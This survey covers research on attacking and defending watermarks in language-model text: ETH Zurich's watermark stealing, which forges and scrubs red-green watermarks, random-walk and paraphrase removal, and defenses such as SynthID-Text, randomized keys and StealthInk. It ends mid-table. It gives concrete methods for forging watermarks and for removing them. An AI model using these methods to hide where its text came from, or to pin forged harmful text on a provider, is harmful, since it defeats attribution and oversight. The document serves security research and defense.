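# Reception and criticism of Nikola Jovanović's watermark attack research

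## What the ETH Zurich attacks showed and how they were first received

A text watermark is a statistical signal that a language model's provider puts into the model's text while the model generates it. Readers do not notice the signal, but a detector, a program that holds the provider's secret key, can find it and attribute the text to that model. Text watermarks were mostly a research subject until August 2, 2026, when the European Union's AI Act began to require providers to mark generated content in a machine-readable way, as *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) describes. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic told users in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that its future Claude models would carry such a signal.

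In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) of ETH Zurich reported that someone who can only send prompts to a watermarked model can learn enough about the watermark's secret rules to forge or remove it. They knew of no deployed text watermark at the time, so they ran their experiments on open models that they had watermarked themselves.

### How a red-green watermark works

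Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score (a "logit"), turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed changing the logits before the draw. In the private form of the method, the provider's software feeds the preceding token and a secret key into a function whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. The software uses that output to split the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then adds a fixed bonus to the logit of every green token. With a bonus of 2, a typical setting, the odds of any green token against any red one rise about sevenfold.

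The bonus makes the model tend to pick a green word when several words would do equally well, but it changes almost nothing when only one word fits, as with "Obama" after "Barack". Red-green watermarks are therefore strong in essays and weak in code or memorized passages. Researchers call this family KGW, after its authors.

Detection does not require the model. The detector rebuilds the split at each position, counts the green tokens and computes

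z = (green count − γL) / √(Lγ(1−γ))

where L is the length of the text in tokens and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. The term γL is the number of green tokens that chance alone would give, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number. Take a text of 400 tokens with γ = 0.25. Chance gives 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 8.7. A provider who accepts a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 (one ordinary text in a thousand wrongly flagged) sets the threshold at z ≈ 3.09, which works out to about 127 green tokens, or 32% of the text. At 100 tokens the same threshold takes 39%. Longer texts need a smaller excess, which is why they are easier to detect and harder to clean.

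That error rate holds only for text whose writer had no knowledge of the green list, so the formula gives no guarantee when the writer has learned part of it.

### Two attacks and a supposed trade-off

An attacker might want to spoof a watermark or scrub it. Spoofing, or forgery, means producing text that the detector wrongly attributes to the watermarked model, which can embarrass a provider if the text is toxic. Scrubbing means rewriting watermarked text so that the detector no longer flags it, which can hide the use of a model in plagiarism or spam.

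Kirchenbauer and colleagues foresaw part of the danger in 2023, pointing out that an attacker could tabulate which tokens tend to follow which in the model's output and infer the lists from the frequencies. Their defense was to let more than one preceding token determine the split. The number of such tokens is the context size. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each extra token of context multiplies the number of combinations to tabulate by 50,000. But a long context makes the watermark easier to damage by editing, because changing one token can change the colors of several tokens after it. The group's follow-up, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), confirmed that watermarks with small context sizes best survived machine paraphrasing.

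Researchers generally concluded from this that a longer context made a watermark harder to spoof but easier to scrub, so a designer had to choose which attack to guard against. The follow-up paper favored a variant called SelfHash as a partial solution. SelfHash hashes the candidate token and the three tokens before it, but only the candidate and whichever of the four has the lowest hash value (the output of a scrambling function) determine the candidate's color. Editing one token therefore affects fewer of its neighbors. Many considered SelfHash safe from spoofing, and the ETH team made it their main target.

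### Stealing the rules

Jovanović and colleagues call their method watermark stealing. The attacker approximates the watermark's secret rules by comparing token frequencies in many responses from the watermarked model with those in a matching set of ordinary text. If a token follows a certain context much more often in the watermarked responses, it is probably green there. These comparisons give the attacker a rough map of the green lists without recovering the key.

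Most three-token contexts never appear twice, so a map built from them should be very sparse. In SelfHash, however, a single token often determines the split. This makes the watermark more robust to edits, but it also lets an attacker learn about the full rule from statistics on one or two tokens of context, which draw on far more examples. When the team removed these statistics from the attack, average spoofing success fell from around 80% to below 50%.

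Once the attacker has the map, they use it to steer a second model that they control. To forge watermarked text, they steer the model toward tokens that are probably green. To remove the watermark from an existing text, they have a model paraphrase it while steering away from those tokens. Neither attack requires further queries to the target model.

How alarming the attacks are depends on the threat model, meaning what the attacker knows, can access and can afford. In the main experiments, the attacker knew the watermarking scheme and its parameters but not the key. Security researchers usually assume this, on the principle that a system should stay safe even when everything except the key is public. The other assumptions made the attack harder. The attacker had no access to the detector or to unwatermarked text from the target model, and had to use a different model to estimate what ordinary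 text looks like.

Practice in 2026 only partly matches these conditions. Anthropic has said that its watermark is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, but Desyatirikov (2026) notes in *Watermark Claims Under Test* that Anthropic has not disclosed the context length or key schedule. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company also limits access to its detector to some enterprises and to eligible organizations such as regulators, media and independent researchers.

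### What the attacks achieved

The team used a query budget of 30,000 responses. They estimated the cost at $42 by applying ChatGPT's January 2024 prices to that volume of text, though they did not attack ChatGPT itself. Attacks using around 10,000 queries were nearly as successful.

The researchers counted a spoofing attempt as successful only if a detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 flagged the text as watermarked and GPT-4 gave it at least 6.5 out of 10 for accuracy, consistency and style. The quality requirement matters because an attack that produces gibberish is of little use, and *MarkSec* (2026), a later benchmark, found that removal rates alone can overstate an attack's practical strength. On SelfHash, success averaged just over 80% when the attacker used the open model Mistral-7B, and ranged from 55% to 95% across other attacker models. The attack also worked for harmful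 text, with 87% of the attacker's answers to harmful prompts passing as watermarked output from Llama-2-13B, one of the target models, even though that model refused every harmful prompt in the test set.

The scrubbing results were more surprising, because earlier work had discussed learning the rules only as a route to forgery. The team focused on long texts, averaging more than 1,000 tokens, because ordinary paraphrasing already removes most watermarks from short ones. Used alone, the standard paraphraser DIPPER scrubbed SelfHash from between 0% and 3% of these texts. With the stolen rules, it succeeded on 76% to 90%, counting only paraphrases that stayed close to the original meaning. The best alternative, five rounds of plain paraphrasing, averaged under 25%. The paraphrases made with the stolen rules were less fluent by the usual automatic measure and slightly further from the source.

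The team also tested other red-green schemes. The table gives success rates on creative-writing prompts against Llama-2-7B. Unigram uses one fixed green list throughout, KGW-Soft is the 2023 design, and KGW2-Sum combines three preceding tokens with equal weight.

| Scheme | Preceding tokens used | Spoofing | Scrubbing, paraphraser alone | Scrubbing with stolen rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 0 | 79% | 11% | 94% |
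| KGW-Soft | 1 | 82% | 26% | 85% |
| SelfHash | 3, plus the candidate | 81% | 2% | 90% |
| KGW2-Sum | 3 | 54% | 79% | 98% |

When an attacker only paraphrases, there is a trade-off between resisting forgery and resisting scrubbing. KGW2-Sum is the hardest scheme to forge and by far the easiest to scrub. The other schemes are easier to forge but were supposed to resist scrubbing better. Once an attacker steals a watermark by learning its rules, these schemes lose most of that resistance, leaving the provider with a watermark that is easy both to forge and to remove.

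Context size still matters despite this result. Forgery succeeded considerably less often against KGW2-Sum, and parts of the attack exploited SelfHash specifically. The experiments refute the idea that making a watermark easier to forge makes it harder to remove, but they leave open whether some other design could resist both attacks.

### Can an outsider tell that a watermark is there?

The stealing attacker already knows that the model has a watermark. In May 2024, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues at the same lab presented statistical tests that outsiders can use to detect one from only prompts and responses. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) includes a test for each of three families of watermark.

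To test for a red-green watermark, the tester asks the model to repeat a sentence and finish it with a word from a short list, such as four fruits. The tester varies both the opening of the sentence and the last few tokens before the choice. Any model may choose some fruits more often than others, but with a red-green watermark, how often it chooses each fruit should change with those last few tokens, and in the same direction whatever the opening.

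"Fixed-sampling" watermarks draw their randomness from a secret sequence of limited length, which limits how many different answers the model can give to one prompt. If the sequence has 256 possible starting points, 1,000 requests for a story opening should yield only about 251 distinct responses. An unwatermarked model would give close to 1,000.

Cache-augmented watermarks keep a record of contexts they have already marked and switch off when one recurs. To detect one, the tester compares the model's choices between two options with the record full and with it empty. A difference reveals the watermark. This matters because the designers of fixed-sampling and cache-augmented schemes had aimed to preserve the model's output distribution, and had presented being hard to notice as one of the benefits.

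On open models, the median results indicated a watermark only when the model carried one from the matching family. Gloaguen and colleagues estimated the cost at under $3 for the red-green test and well under a dollar for the others. They then ran all three tests on the commercial interfaces of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and found no strong evidence of a watermark in any of them. The lowest of the nine p-values was 0.135, well above the usual cutoff of 0.05. They said they could not conclude whether the models were watermarked, since a provider might use a scheme outside the three families.

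Later evidence strengthens the case for that caution. Desyatirikov ran the red-green test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says it watermarks, and detected nothing in ten initial configurations. One possible reason is that SynthID-Text also leaves repeated contexts unmarked. If the provider's software counts the prompt as earlier text, the sentence that the model copies back is a repeat, so the word the tester measures would carry no mark even though the watermark is active elsewhere. Desyatirikov reproduced this failure on a local model but could not establish that Claude works this way.

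In a redesigned test, which makes the model assemble a long number instead of copying it, the share of answers naming Fable's favorite word moved by up to 57 percentage points between contexts, against 7 and 12 points on two Claude models that had no watermark at the time. Fable refused 44% of the requests, unevenly across contexts, so the outcome was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had fixed in advance. After Anthropic listed one of the comparison models, Sonnet 5, as watermarked, its shift rose from 12 to 47 points, while the shift for the other, Haiku 4.5, barely changed. A watermark is the most likely explanation for the Fable result, and the null results of 2024 now look like weak evidence that GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini had none.

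### First reactions

Press coverage of the stealing attack began in March 2024, before the work was peer reviewed. Jovanović and colleagues presented it as a workshop poster at the ICLR conference that May and published the full paper at ICML. MIT Technology Review opened its article, *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text*, by claiming that such attacks render watermarks "useless". Staab told the magazine that the best current techniques did not meet regulators' requirements. Soheil Feizi, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, said the work "underscores the importance of exercising caution" before deploying detectors on a large scale. Feizi was not involved in the work, and his own research had found watermarks vulnerable to spoofing.

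Jovanović's comments were milder than the article's opening. Jovanović still considered watermarks the most promising way to detect AI-generated content, but thought they needed more research before wide deployment. "If it's better than nothing, it is still useful," Jovanović said. The paper also expresses optimism about watermarking and objects mainly to claims that it is ready.

That November, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cited the paper in a report on synthetic content and repeated the 80% spoofing figure. NIST judged that spoofing alone may not be a major security risk if the only aim is to separate synthetic text from human text, whichever model produced it. A forgery that a second model writes from scratch is still synthetic. That reasoning applies less well to a variant in which the ETH team paraphrased existing unwatermarked text to add the watermark,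 with at least 74% success, because the ideas and most of the content could then be a person's own. NIST also warned that forged watermarks damage reputations and trust, and that knowing which words a watermark makes more likely can help an attacker remove it even from longer texts.

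## Mathematical limits on watermarks and how the stealing attack differs

In 2023, before the stealing attack, two groups published mathematical arguments that text watermarks are unreliable. Their results apply to whole classes of detectors, including ones that nobody has designed yet. Soheil Feizi, who urged caution when the press covered the ETH work, co-wrote the earlier of the two. Both results mainly concern removing watermarks, and both depend on assumptions that other researchers dispute.

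### A limit on every detector

If people and a language model wrote in exactly the same way, no detector could tell their texts apart. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) turned this observation into a formula. It measures the difference between human and model writing by the total variation distance (TV), the largest gap, over all sets of texts, between the two sources' probabilities of producing a text in the set. TV is 0 when the sources are identical and 1 when no text could come from both.

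They measured a detector by its AUROC, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For any detector,

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Because the texts a detector flags form a set, the share of machine texts it flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. Averaging this limit over all possible false positive rates proves the formula. If TV is 0.2, the best possible detector reaches 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. To catch 90% of machine texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones, a detector needs a TV of at least 0.89.

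This bound alone does not threaten a watermark, because a watermark is designed to make TV large. Sadasivan and colleagues therefore applied the bound to paraphrases. Suppose a machine and a group of people each reword the same watermarked passage. The detector's flag rate for the machine's versions can exceed its rate for the human versions by at most the TV between them. If that distance is 0.2 and the detector flags 0.1% of the human versions, it catches at most 20.1% of the machine's. To catch more, the provider would have to wrongly flag more of the human versions.

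Kirchenbauer and colleagues objected that computers do not produce true randomness, so a model can output only a limited set of texts. A person would almost never write one of them, which puts TV close to 1. Sadasivan and colleagues replied that a detector can exploit this only if it knows the seed behind the random numbers. A watermarking provider knows its own key, but a paraphraser running on the attacker's computer uses a seed the provider doesn't know.

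Nobody can measure TV directly for a real paraphraser, because there are far too many possible texts. As indirect evidence, the team sorted the vocabulary into five groups, replaced every token with its group, and found that larger GPT-2 models came closer to human text. This evidence is weak because the grouping discards most of what makes up language and the test did not involve paraphrasers.

Their attack experiments are more persuasive. They ran passages of about 300 tokens through a paraphraser up to five times, which they call recursive paraphrasing. At a false positive rate of 1%, detection of a red-green watermark fell from 99.3% to as low as 9.7%. Human raters judged that about 70% of the paraphrases from the main paraphraser, DIPPER, preserved the content well.

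Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the bound applies to a detector that sees only one sample, but someone investigating a suspected bot account can look at hundreds of posts. If the samples are independent, the TV between collections of human and AI text approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow, so detection eventually succeeds unless the two sources are identical. The number of samples needed grows roughly with 1/TV², so halving the distance quadruples it. In one test, giving a simple classifier two passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Paraphrasing reduced detection by about 15%, but detection still improved with longer texts.

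Sadasivan and colleagues answered that sentences in one document are not independent, and that a teacher cannot ask a student for several more essays. Chakraborty and colleagues had a version of their proof for dependent samples, though it requires more samples. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) accepts that longer texts may contain more evidence but points out that the bound does not guarantee an error rate that falls toward zero. A longer text helps detect a watermark only if an excess of green tokens survives paraphrasing, but even a slight excess becomes detectable once the text is long enough.

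Sadasivan and colleagues demonstrated forgery but did not prove a theorem about it. They queried a small watermarked model a million times and recorded which of 181 common words tended to follow which. A person then wrote a passage using a tool that suggested words that were probably green. The passage was repetitive, beginning "the first thing you do will be the best thing you do", and its z-score was 4.36, just above the detector's threshold of 4. Jovanović and colleagues found that this way of querying could not be applied to models trained to follow instructions, and their automated attack needed far fewer queries.

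### Removing any watermark by a random walk

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues sought a more general result in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), which appeared at ICML 2024. They call a watermark "strong" if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without making the text significantly worse, and "weak" if it resists only a specified set of changes, such as edits up to a certain number of words. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions.

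This definition requires the attacker to preserve quality, but not meaning. A student who wants to hide the use of a model, for example, could submit a different essay that would earn the same grade. This is easier than passing the ETH scrubbing tests, which counted only paraphrases close to the original.

The first assumption is that the attacker can judge whether a new text answers the prompt as well as the original did. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality at least some of the time and that, over many repetitions, can lead from any good answer to any other. The attack then works as follows:

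1. The attacker starts from the watermarked text and makes a small random change.
2. If the result is at least as good as the original, the attacker keeps it. Otherwise the attacker discards it and tries another change.
3. The attacker repeats this until the current text no longer depends on the starting point. Mathematicians say that the random walk has "mixed".

The attack works because any useful watermark must have a low false positive rate. For any fixed text, a randomly chosen key will almost never cause the detector to flag it. The attacker's changes do not depend on the key, so once the walk has mixed, the final text is effectively independent of the key, and the detector will flag it about as rarely as ordinary writing. The provider cannot solve this by making the detector more sensitive, because it would then flag more unwatermarked text.

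In its simple form, the theorem gives the attacker a success rate of about (1 − false positive rate)/2, or just under 50% when the false positive rate is 1 in 1,000. The rate is halved because this form covers only starting texts of at least median quality. If the assumptions also hold for poorer texts, the success rate approaches 100%. The number of attempts grows with the time the walk takes to mix, which the theorem does not specify.

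Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 200-token texts from Llama-2-7B, using a weaker model to replace short stretches of words. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for KGW, from 8.2 to 1.5 for Unigram, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for a distortion-free watermark, which leaves the model's output distribution unchanged on average over secret keys. GPT-4, acting as judge, only slightly preferred the original texts.

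Some prompts have only one good answer, so the walk has no other good answer to move to. Zhang and colleagues respond that a provider cannot watermark such an answer either, since watermarking also requires several good options to choose from. They expect better models to help attackers more than defenders because they consider judging a text easier than writing one.

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both assumptions and found them doubtful. To see whether the walk mixes, they took two answers to the same prompt, altered one up to 1,000 times, and asked language models which answer the result came from. The models identified the origin in all 4,555 tests. To check the quality assumption, they compared automated judges with human ones. The best automated judge had an F1 score of only 77%, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false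 alarms. On average, the attack removed the watermark from 26% of texts, and from about 10% when counting only texts that human reviewers found at least as good as the original.

They also doubt that small changes can connect all good answers. Turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* a few words at a time would probably produce muddled mixtures of the two, which a strict judge would reject.

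These findings challenge the theorem's premises rather than its proof, and they are weaker evidence for watermarks than the averages suggest. A text can keep its subject and outline, which may be enough to identify its origin, after edits to its wording have removed the watermark. The 26% average also includes kinds of edits that almost never worked, while a real attacker would choose the most effective kind. Rewriting one sentence at a time removed SIR, a watermark based on the meaning of the preceding text, from 75% of texts, or 49% after human review. For KGW the figures were 57% and 20%. The adjusted figures are rough because reviewers saw at most 20 texts for each combination of watermark and edit.

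### How stealing compares

The ETH team measured how often an attack succeeded against particular red-green schemes rather than proving a theorem, so their result is narrower than the other two but more concrete.

| | Total variation bound | Random walk | Watermark stealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | A ceiling on any detector for a given TV | Removal is possible for any scheme if two assumptions hold | High measured success against several red-green schemes |
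| What the attacker needs | A paraphraser that rewords texts much as people do | A quality judge and a source of small changes, but no knowledge of the scheme | The scheme's design, though not its key, and thousands of responses |
| Removal or forgery | Removal | Removal | Both |
| Could a new scheme escape? | Not if the paraphrases are close enough to human ones | Not while the assumptions hold | Yes, if its outputs do not give away its rules |

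Knowing something about the watermark makes it much easier to remove. The ETH team compared its own attack with five rounds of plain paraphrasing, the method of Sadasivan and colleagues, on texts over three times as long as those in the original study. Plain paraphrasing removed the SelfHash watermark from between 12% and 32% of texts, depending on the model and the type of prompt, while a single round guided by the stolen rules removed it from between 76% and 90%. The guided paraphrases also stayed closer in meaning to the originals and were about as fluent. Recursive paraphrasing, however, requires no queries to the target model and no knowledge of the scheme.

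Stealing is therefore the more pressing problem for a provider with a red-green watermark. Designers also have more hope of solving it, particularly when it is used for forgery.

### Why forgery may be preventable

The impossibility argument for removal does not apply to forgery. A useful detector flags very few of all possible texts, so an attacker who takes a long enough random walk from a watermarked text will almost certainly end at an unmarked one. A forger must instead find one of the rare texts that the detector flags. A random walk does not help with that, and cryptography can make such searches infeasible. With a digital signature, for example, anyone can check that a message came from the holder of a private key, but nobody without the key can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

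Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) distinguish "soundness" from "unforgeability" in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*. Most watermarking papers offer only soundness, the weaker property. It is the ordinary false positive guarantee and covers only text written independently of the keys. Unforgeability also covers text from an attacker who has studied the model's outputs. The ETH attack showed that red-green schemes lack unforgeability.

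The simplest way to make a watermark unforgeable is to sign the opening block of a text and hide the signature in the words that follow. However, any change to the opening block invalidates the signature. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) identified this weakness in its own scheme and in an earlier one by Fairoze and colleagues, and called for signatures that tolerate small changes.

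Lin and colleagues built such signatures two months later. Their method uses a "property-preserving hash", a function that compresses a text into a short digest while keeping enough information to show whether two texts are close. The provider signs the digest instead of the exact text and hides the signature in the model's output. A detector can then check that the signature is genuine and that the text is close to the one the provider signed.

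They prove that, except with negligible probability, a text passes the detector only if it is close to a response the attacker received from the model. This holds even if the attacker can query the model and the detector and, in the public version, has the key used for checking. Without the keys, no efficient observer can distinguish the model's output from unwatermarked text. This would block stealing as the ETH team practiced it, because any difference in token frequencies that revealed the rules would also reveal the watermark.

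The word "close" is a necessary concession because, if the detector must still recognize a text after light editing, an attacker can lightly edit a genuine response and keep the watermark. Changing a few words may reverse a sentence's meaning. Lin and colleagues address this by letting the detector recover most of the original passage, so that a person can compare the two versions and decide who is responsible for the difference.

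The scheme's proven resistance to editing covers only substitutions, where one symbol replaces another and everything else stays in place. Inserting or deleting a word shifts all the text after it, so the guarantee no longer applies, and it does not cover paraphrasing either. The scheme is a weak watermark in Zhang and colleagues' terms, so it does not contradict their theorem. A provider that adopted it would have strong protection against someone framing its model for a toxic text, but little against a student who uses a paraphrasing tool to avoid detection.

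## Watermark designs tested against the stealing attack

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text was the first text watermark that a company publicly said it was using at large scale. Google uses it in the Gemini app and website, and released the code after *Nature* published the method in October 2024. The developers had not studied how easily an attacker could forge the watermark. Two months after the *Nature* publication, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) tried the stealing attack on it in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*. The Gemini app is unsuited to thousands of similar queries, so they applied SynthID-Text, with its default settings, to a local copy of Llama-2-7B. Their results also matter for Claude, because Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, although its settings may differ.

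### Why SynthID-Text is hard to forge

SynthID-Text, like a red-green watermark, uses the secret key and the preceding tokens to determine which tokens to favor. Its method, "tournament sampling", in its basic form draws several candidate tokens from the model and matches them in pairs. In each round, every candidate gets a secret score computed from the key and the context, and the higher-scoring candidate in each pair advances. The last candidate left becomes the next token. A token can score well in some rounds and badly in others, so the size of the advantage varies among favored tokens, whereas a red-green watermark gives them all the same bonus.

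In any one context, however, the same tokens always gain the same advantages. This regularity let the ETH group's red-green test detect the watermark on the local model with near certainty, as long as the tester estimated the context size correctly. A stealing attacker tries to learn the same regularity.

To find out which parts of the design resist forgery, Jovanović and colleagues built it up in stages. They collected 30,000 responses at each stage and counted a forgery as successful only if it passed both the detector and the quality check from their original study. Against a simpler red-green scheme with a shorter context, the attack succeeded 82% of the time. Each stage then lowered that rate:

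- **Longer context.** With a context of four tokens, which leaves the attacker fewer examples of each combination, success fell to 15%.
- **Tournament sampling.** This reduced success to 9%. The team's explanation is that the attack assumes an equal boost for every green token. When they added tournament sampling directly to the scheme with the shorter context, success fell from 82% to 30%, which supports this explanation.
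- **Caching.** Because SynthID-Text leaves repeated contexts unmarked, the attacker's collection of text contains less of the signal, and success dropped to 4%.

Tripling the collection to 90,000 responses brought the success rate back up to 15%. The team concluded that forgery may still be possible but much more costly. At the prices they used for the original attack, however, 90,000 responses would cost only about $130.

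A provider can counter the larger attack by changing the detector. SynthID-Text has an optional "Bayesian" detector, which the provider trains on watermarked responses from its own model and on ordinary human text. The detector therefore responds partly to the model's style, not just to the watermark. A forger uses a different model, and forgeries succeeded against this detector only 5% of the time, even with 90,000 responses. However, the provider needs training data and gives up some of the statistical guarantee on false positives.

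The team did not adapt the attack to SynthID-Text, and they left open whether a tailored attack or a budget ten times larger would do better. They also left open whether an attacker could forge the watermark by distillation, training a model on watermarked text until it reproduces the signal. The low success rates are good evidence that SynthID-Text resists the 2024 attack, but weaker evidence that it would resist a determined forger.

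### Easy removal and the return of the trade-off

SynthID-Text did much worse against removal. The standard paraphraser DIPPER, with no stolen information, removed the watermark from over 90% of texts averaging 1,000 tokens, compared with 2% for SelfHash in the original experiments. Guiding it with stolen rules raised success to nearly 100%. Google DeepMind had already found in its own tests that paraphrasing lowered the detector's AUROC to 0.7 on texts of 1,000 tokens, but it did not check the quality of the paraphrases.

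The longer context caused most of this weakness, because replacing one word can spoil the signal at the next four positions as well. Tournament sampling seemed to make the watermark even more fragile, but removal rates were already so high that the team could not measure its effect reliably.

Jovanović and colleagues described the loss from the longer context as "expected per the spoofing-scrubbing tradeoff", a trade-off they had disputed earlier in 2024. The two positions are compatible. The earlier paper showed that watermarks that are easy to steal are also easy to remove. It did not show that every watermark that resists stealing also resists removal, and SynthID-Text is a counterexample. They suggested combining SynthID-Text with SelfHash's way of choosing the context, which might make plain paraphrasing less effective, but did not test the combination.

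### Using several keys

A provider could also try to confuse the attacker by using several secret keys. Some earlier proposals put the watermarks of several keys into the same text, which can lower its quality. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025), presented at ICML 2026, proposed a different way to use the keys. It cited the ETH attack as evidence that forgery remained an open problem once an attacker had enough samples.

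The provider picks one key at random for each response and watermarks the response as usual. The detector checks the text against every key. If it finds no key, it does not attribute the text to the provider. If it finds exactly one, it accepts the text as genuine. If it finds two or more, it rejects the text as a probable forgery.

This rule works because an attacker who collects many responses gets a mixture of watermarks. The attacker learns to favor tokens that are green under several keys, so the forgeries tend to trigger detection under more than one key. Too strong a signal therefore exposes the forgery, whereas under the usual rule a stronger signal always helps the forger.

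Checking several keys gives ordinary text more chances to match one by chance, so the detector must apply a stricter threshold to each. To keep the overall false positive rate at 1% with four keys, each key's rate must be about 0.25%.

Aremu and colleagues also proved a limit on forgery. Suppose there are r keys and a forged text triggers each of them independently with probability p. The chance that it triggers exactly one is

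rp(1 − p)^(r−1) ≤ (1 − 1/r)^(r−1)

With four keys, the forger succeeds at most 42% of the time, when p is 25%. If the forger strengthens the signal until p reaches 90%, success falls to about 0.4%, because nearly every forgery triggers several keys. The 42% limit does not depend on how many responses the forger has collected. Adding keys lowers it only slowly, to 39% with eight keys and never below 37%.

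The proof assumes that each key is equally likely to be detected in a forged text and that the detections are independent. A forger who can sort the model's responses by key breaks these assumptions, because they can then imitate one key without triggering detection of the others. Even without such sorting, the assumptions may not hold exactly. The proof limits forgery success to 50% with two keys, but one set of tests measured 53% for SelfHash and 56% for Unigram. Sampling error could explain the difference, since each set contained only 100 prompts, repeated over five runs.

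The ICML abstract of *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* makes a stronger claim than the full paper. It calls the defense "provably forgery-resistant" as long as attackers cannot easily tell the keys apart, but the full paper also requires independent responses. The abstract also reports that forgery success fell to 2%, a figure from a preliminary study of images.

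For text, the researchers ran an ETH-style attack with 10,000 responses and counted forgeries that were both harmful and accepted as genuine. Each cell in the table gives the attack's success on two sets of harmful prompts, with Mistral-7B as the provider's model. The middle column gives the results when the provider still picks keys at random but accepts a text that triggers any of them.

| Scheme | One key | Four keys, accept any | Four keys, accept exactly one |
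|---|---|---|---|
| SelfHash | 75% and 67% | 50% and 42% | 26% and 23% |
| Unigram | 77% and 64% | 68% and 56% | 16% and 16% |

Accepting any key helps somewhat because mixing the keys dilutes what the attacker learns about each one. But it still accepts forgeries that trigger several keys, which the stricter rule rejects. The two rules differ most for Unigram, whose fixed green lists are easy to learn even from a mixture of keys. Across all four schemes tested, the stricter rule cut the attack's success rate from 64–87% to 15–26%. Against distillation, the rate fell from 82% to 6% on one set of prompts and from 74% to 1% on the other.

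The rule had little effect on genuine text; with four keys, the detector missed 3% of watermarked responses. A harmless user who combines passages from several responses could still trigger two keys, so the researchers recommend reviewing such cases rather than treating them as proof of forgery.

Unlike most teams proposing defenses, Aremu and colleagues also tested attacks adapted to their own design. In one, they told the attacker which key had produced each sample, and the attacker trained a classifier to sort further responses by key. With 5,000 labeled samples per key, the classifier was 92% accurate and forgery success reached 65%.

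A real attacker would not normally have those labels, so a second test is more informative. In that test, the attacker grouped responses by word frequencies and learned from the largest group. With 5,000 responses per key, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against Unigram, close to the rate against a single key. Against SelfHash, it succeeded 38% of the time when the attacker knew the number of keys and 45% when the attacker had to guess it. The attack needed 20,000 responses in total, fewer than the ETH team collected. It failed almost completely against SelfHash when the attacker did not know which scheme the provider used, but security researchers usually assume that the attacker does know.

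Choosing a key at random for each response makes forgery harder but does not prevent it. It barely protects against removal, because each response still carries an ordinary watermark from one key. Paraphrasing guided by stolen rules removed the SelfHash watermark from 88% of texts with four keys and 90% with one key.

### Hiding the statistical bias

The stealing attack depends on finding tokens that the watermark makes more common. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed *StealthInk* to remove this clue by preserving the model's average output. The watermark also carries a message, such as a user ID and the time of the response, so a provider can trace a text to a particular user.

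At each step, the key and the three preceding tokens determine a shuffled order of the vocabulary, and one bit of the message determines which half of that order is red. The software sets the probability of red tokens to zero and doubles that of the others, with an adjustment when the two halves are not equally likely. Averaged over all shuffles, every token keeps its original probability. The detector reads the message by looking for the bit values for which the text contains unusually few red tokens.

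Jiang and colleagues ran the ETH attack with 30,000 queries against StealthInk and two other message-carrying schemes. Among forgeries of acceptable quality, 33% to 67% passed StealthInk's detector at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, compared with 69% to 100% for the other two. These rates exclude low-quality forgeries, which the ETH team counts as failures, so the two teams' results are not directly comparable.

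StealthInk is harder to forge than competing watermarks, but a success rate of one-third or more is high for a watermark designed to hide its statistical bias. A likely reason is that StealthInk's guarantee holds on average across shuffles, while a provider with a fixed key always produces the same shuffle in the same context, so only changes in the message vary the direction of the bias. The attack also succeeded more often with two message bits than with one.

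They argue that an attacker who repeats one prompt many times would learn little, because the time stamp changes the message and the biases cancel out. To prevent the biases from cancelling out, the attacker would have to send a huge number of queries from one account at almost the same instant. The argument is plausible, but they did not test it with an adapted attack.

Even light paraphrasing severely damaged the message. The detector read 92% of the bits correctly in unaltered text but only 57% to 61% after paraphrasing, compared with 50% for guessing. The competing schemes had the same problem.

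### Trying to escape the trade-off

Shen, Huang and Wan (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks*, addressed forgery and removal together. They wanted to use a long context, which makes a watermark hard to steal, without making the watermark fragile, as a long context usually does.

In SelfHash, a paraphraser can disrupt detection by replacing a single token, the one with the lowest hash value in the context. Shen and colleagues reduced the number of possible hash values so that several tokens in the context often share the lowest one. The detector can recover the list from any of these tokens, so the paraphraser has to replace them all. With a context of 16 tokens, this change alone raised detection after a ChatGPT paraphrase from 43% to 73%.

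However, fewer hash values also mean fewer possible green lists, which makes the text more repetitive. Their final scheme, SEEK, therefore divides the vocabulary into groups, one for each hash value. A group uses one split into green and red if its hash value appears anywhere in the context, and a default split if it does not. With the standard six groups, this allows up to 64 different green lists instead of six.

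The table compares SEEK with two versions of SelfHash. It gives the share of forgeries that passed the detector at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, and the share of paraphrased news texts that the detector still caught at a false positive rate of 1 in 100.

| Test | SelfHash, context 4 | SelfHash, context 6 | SEEK, context 6 |
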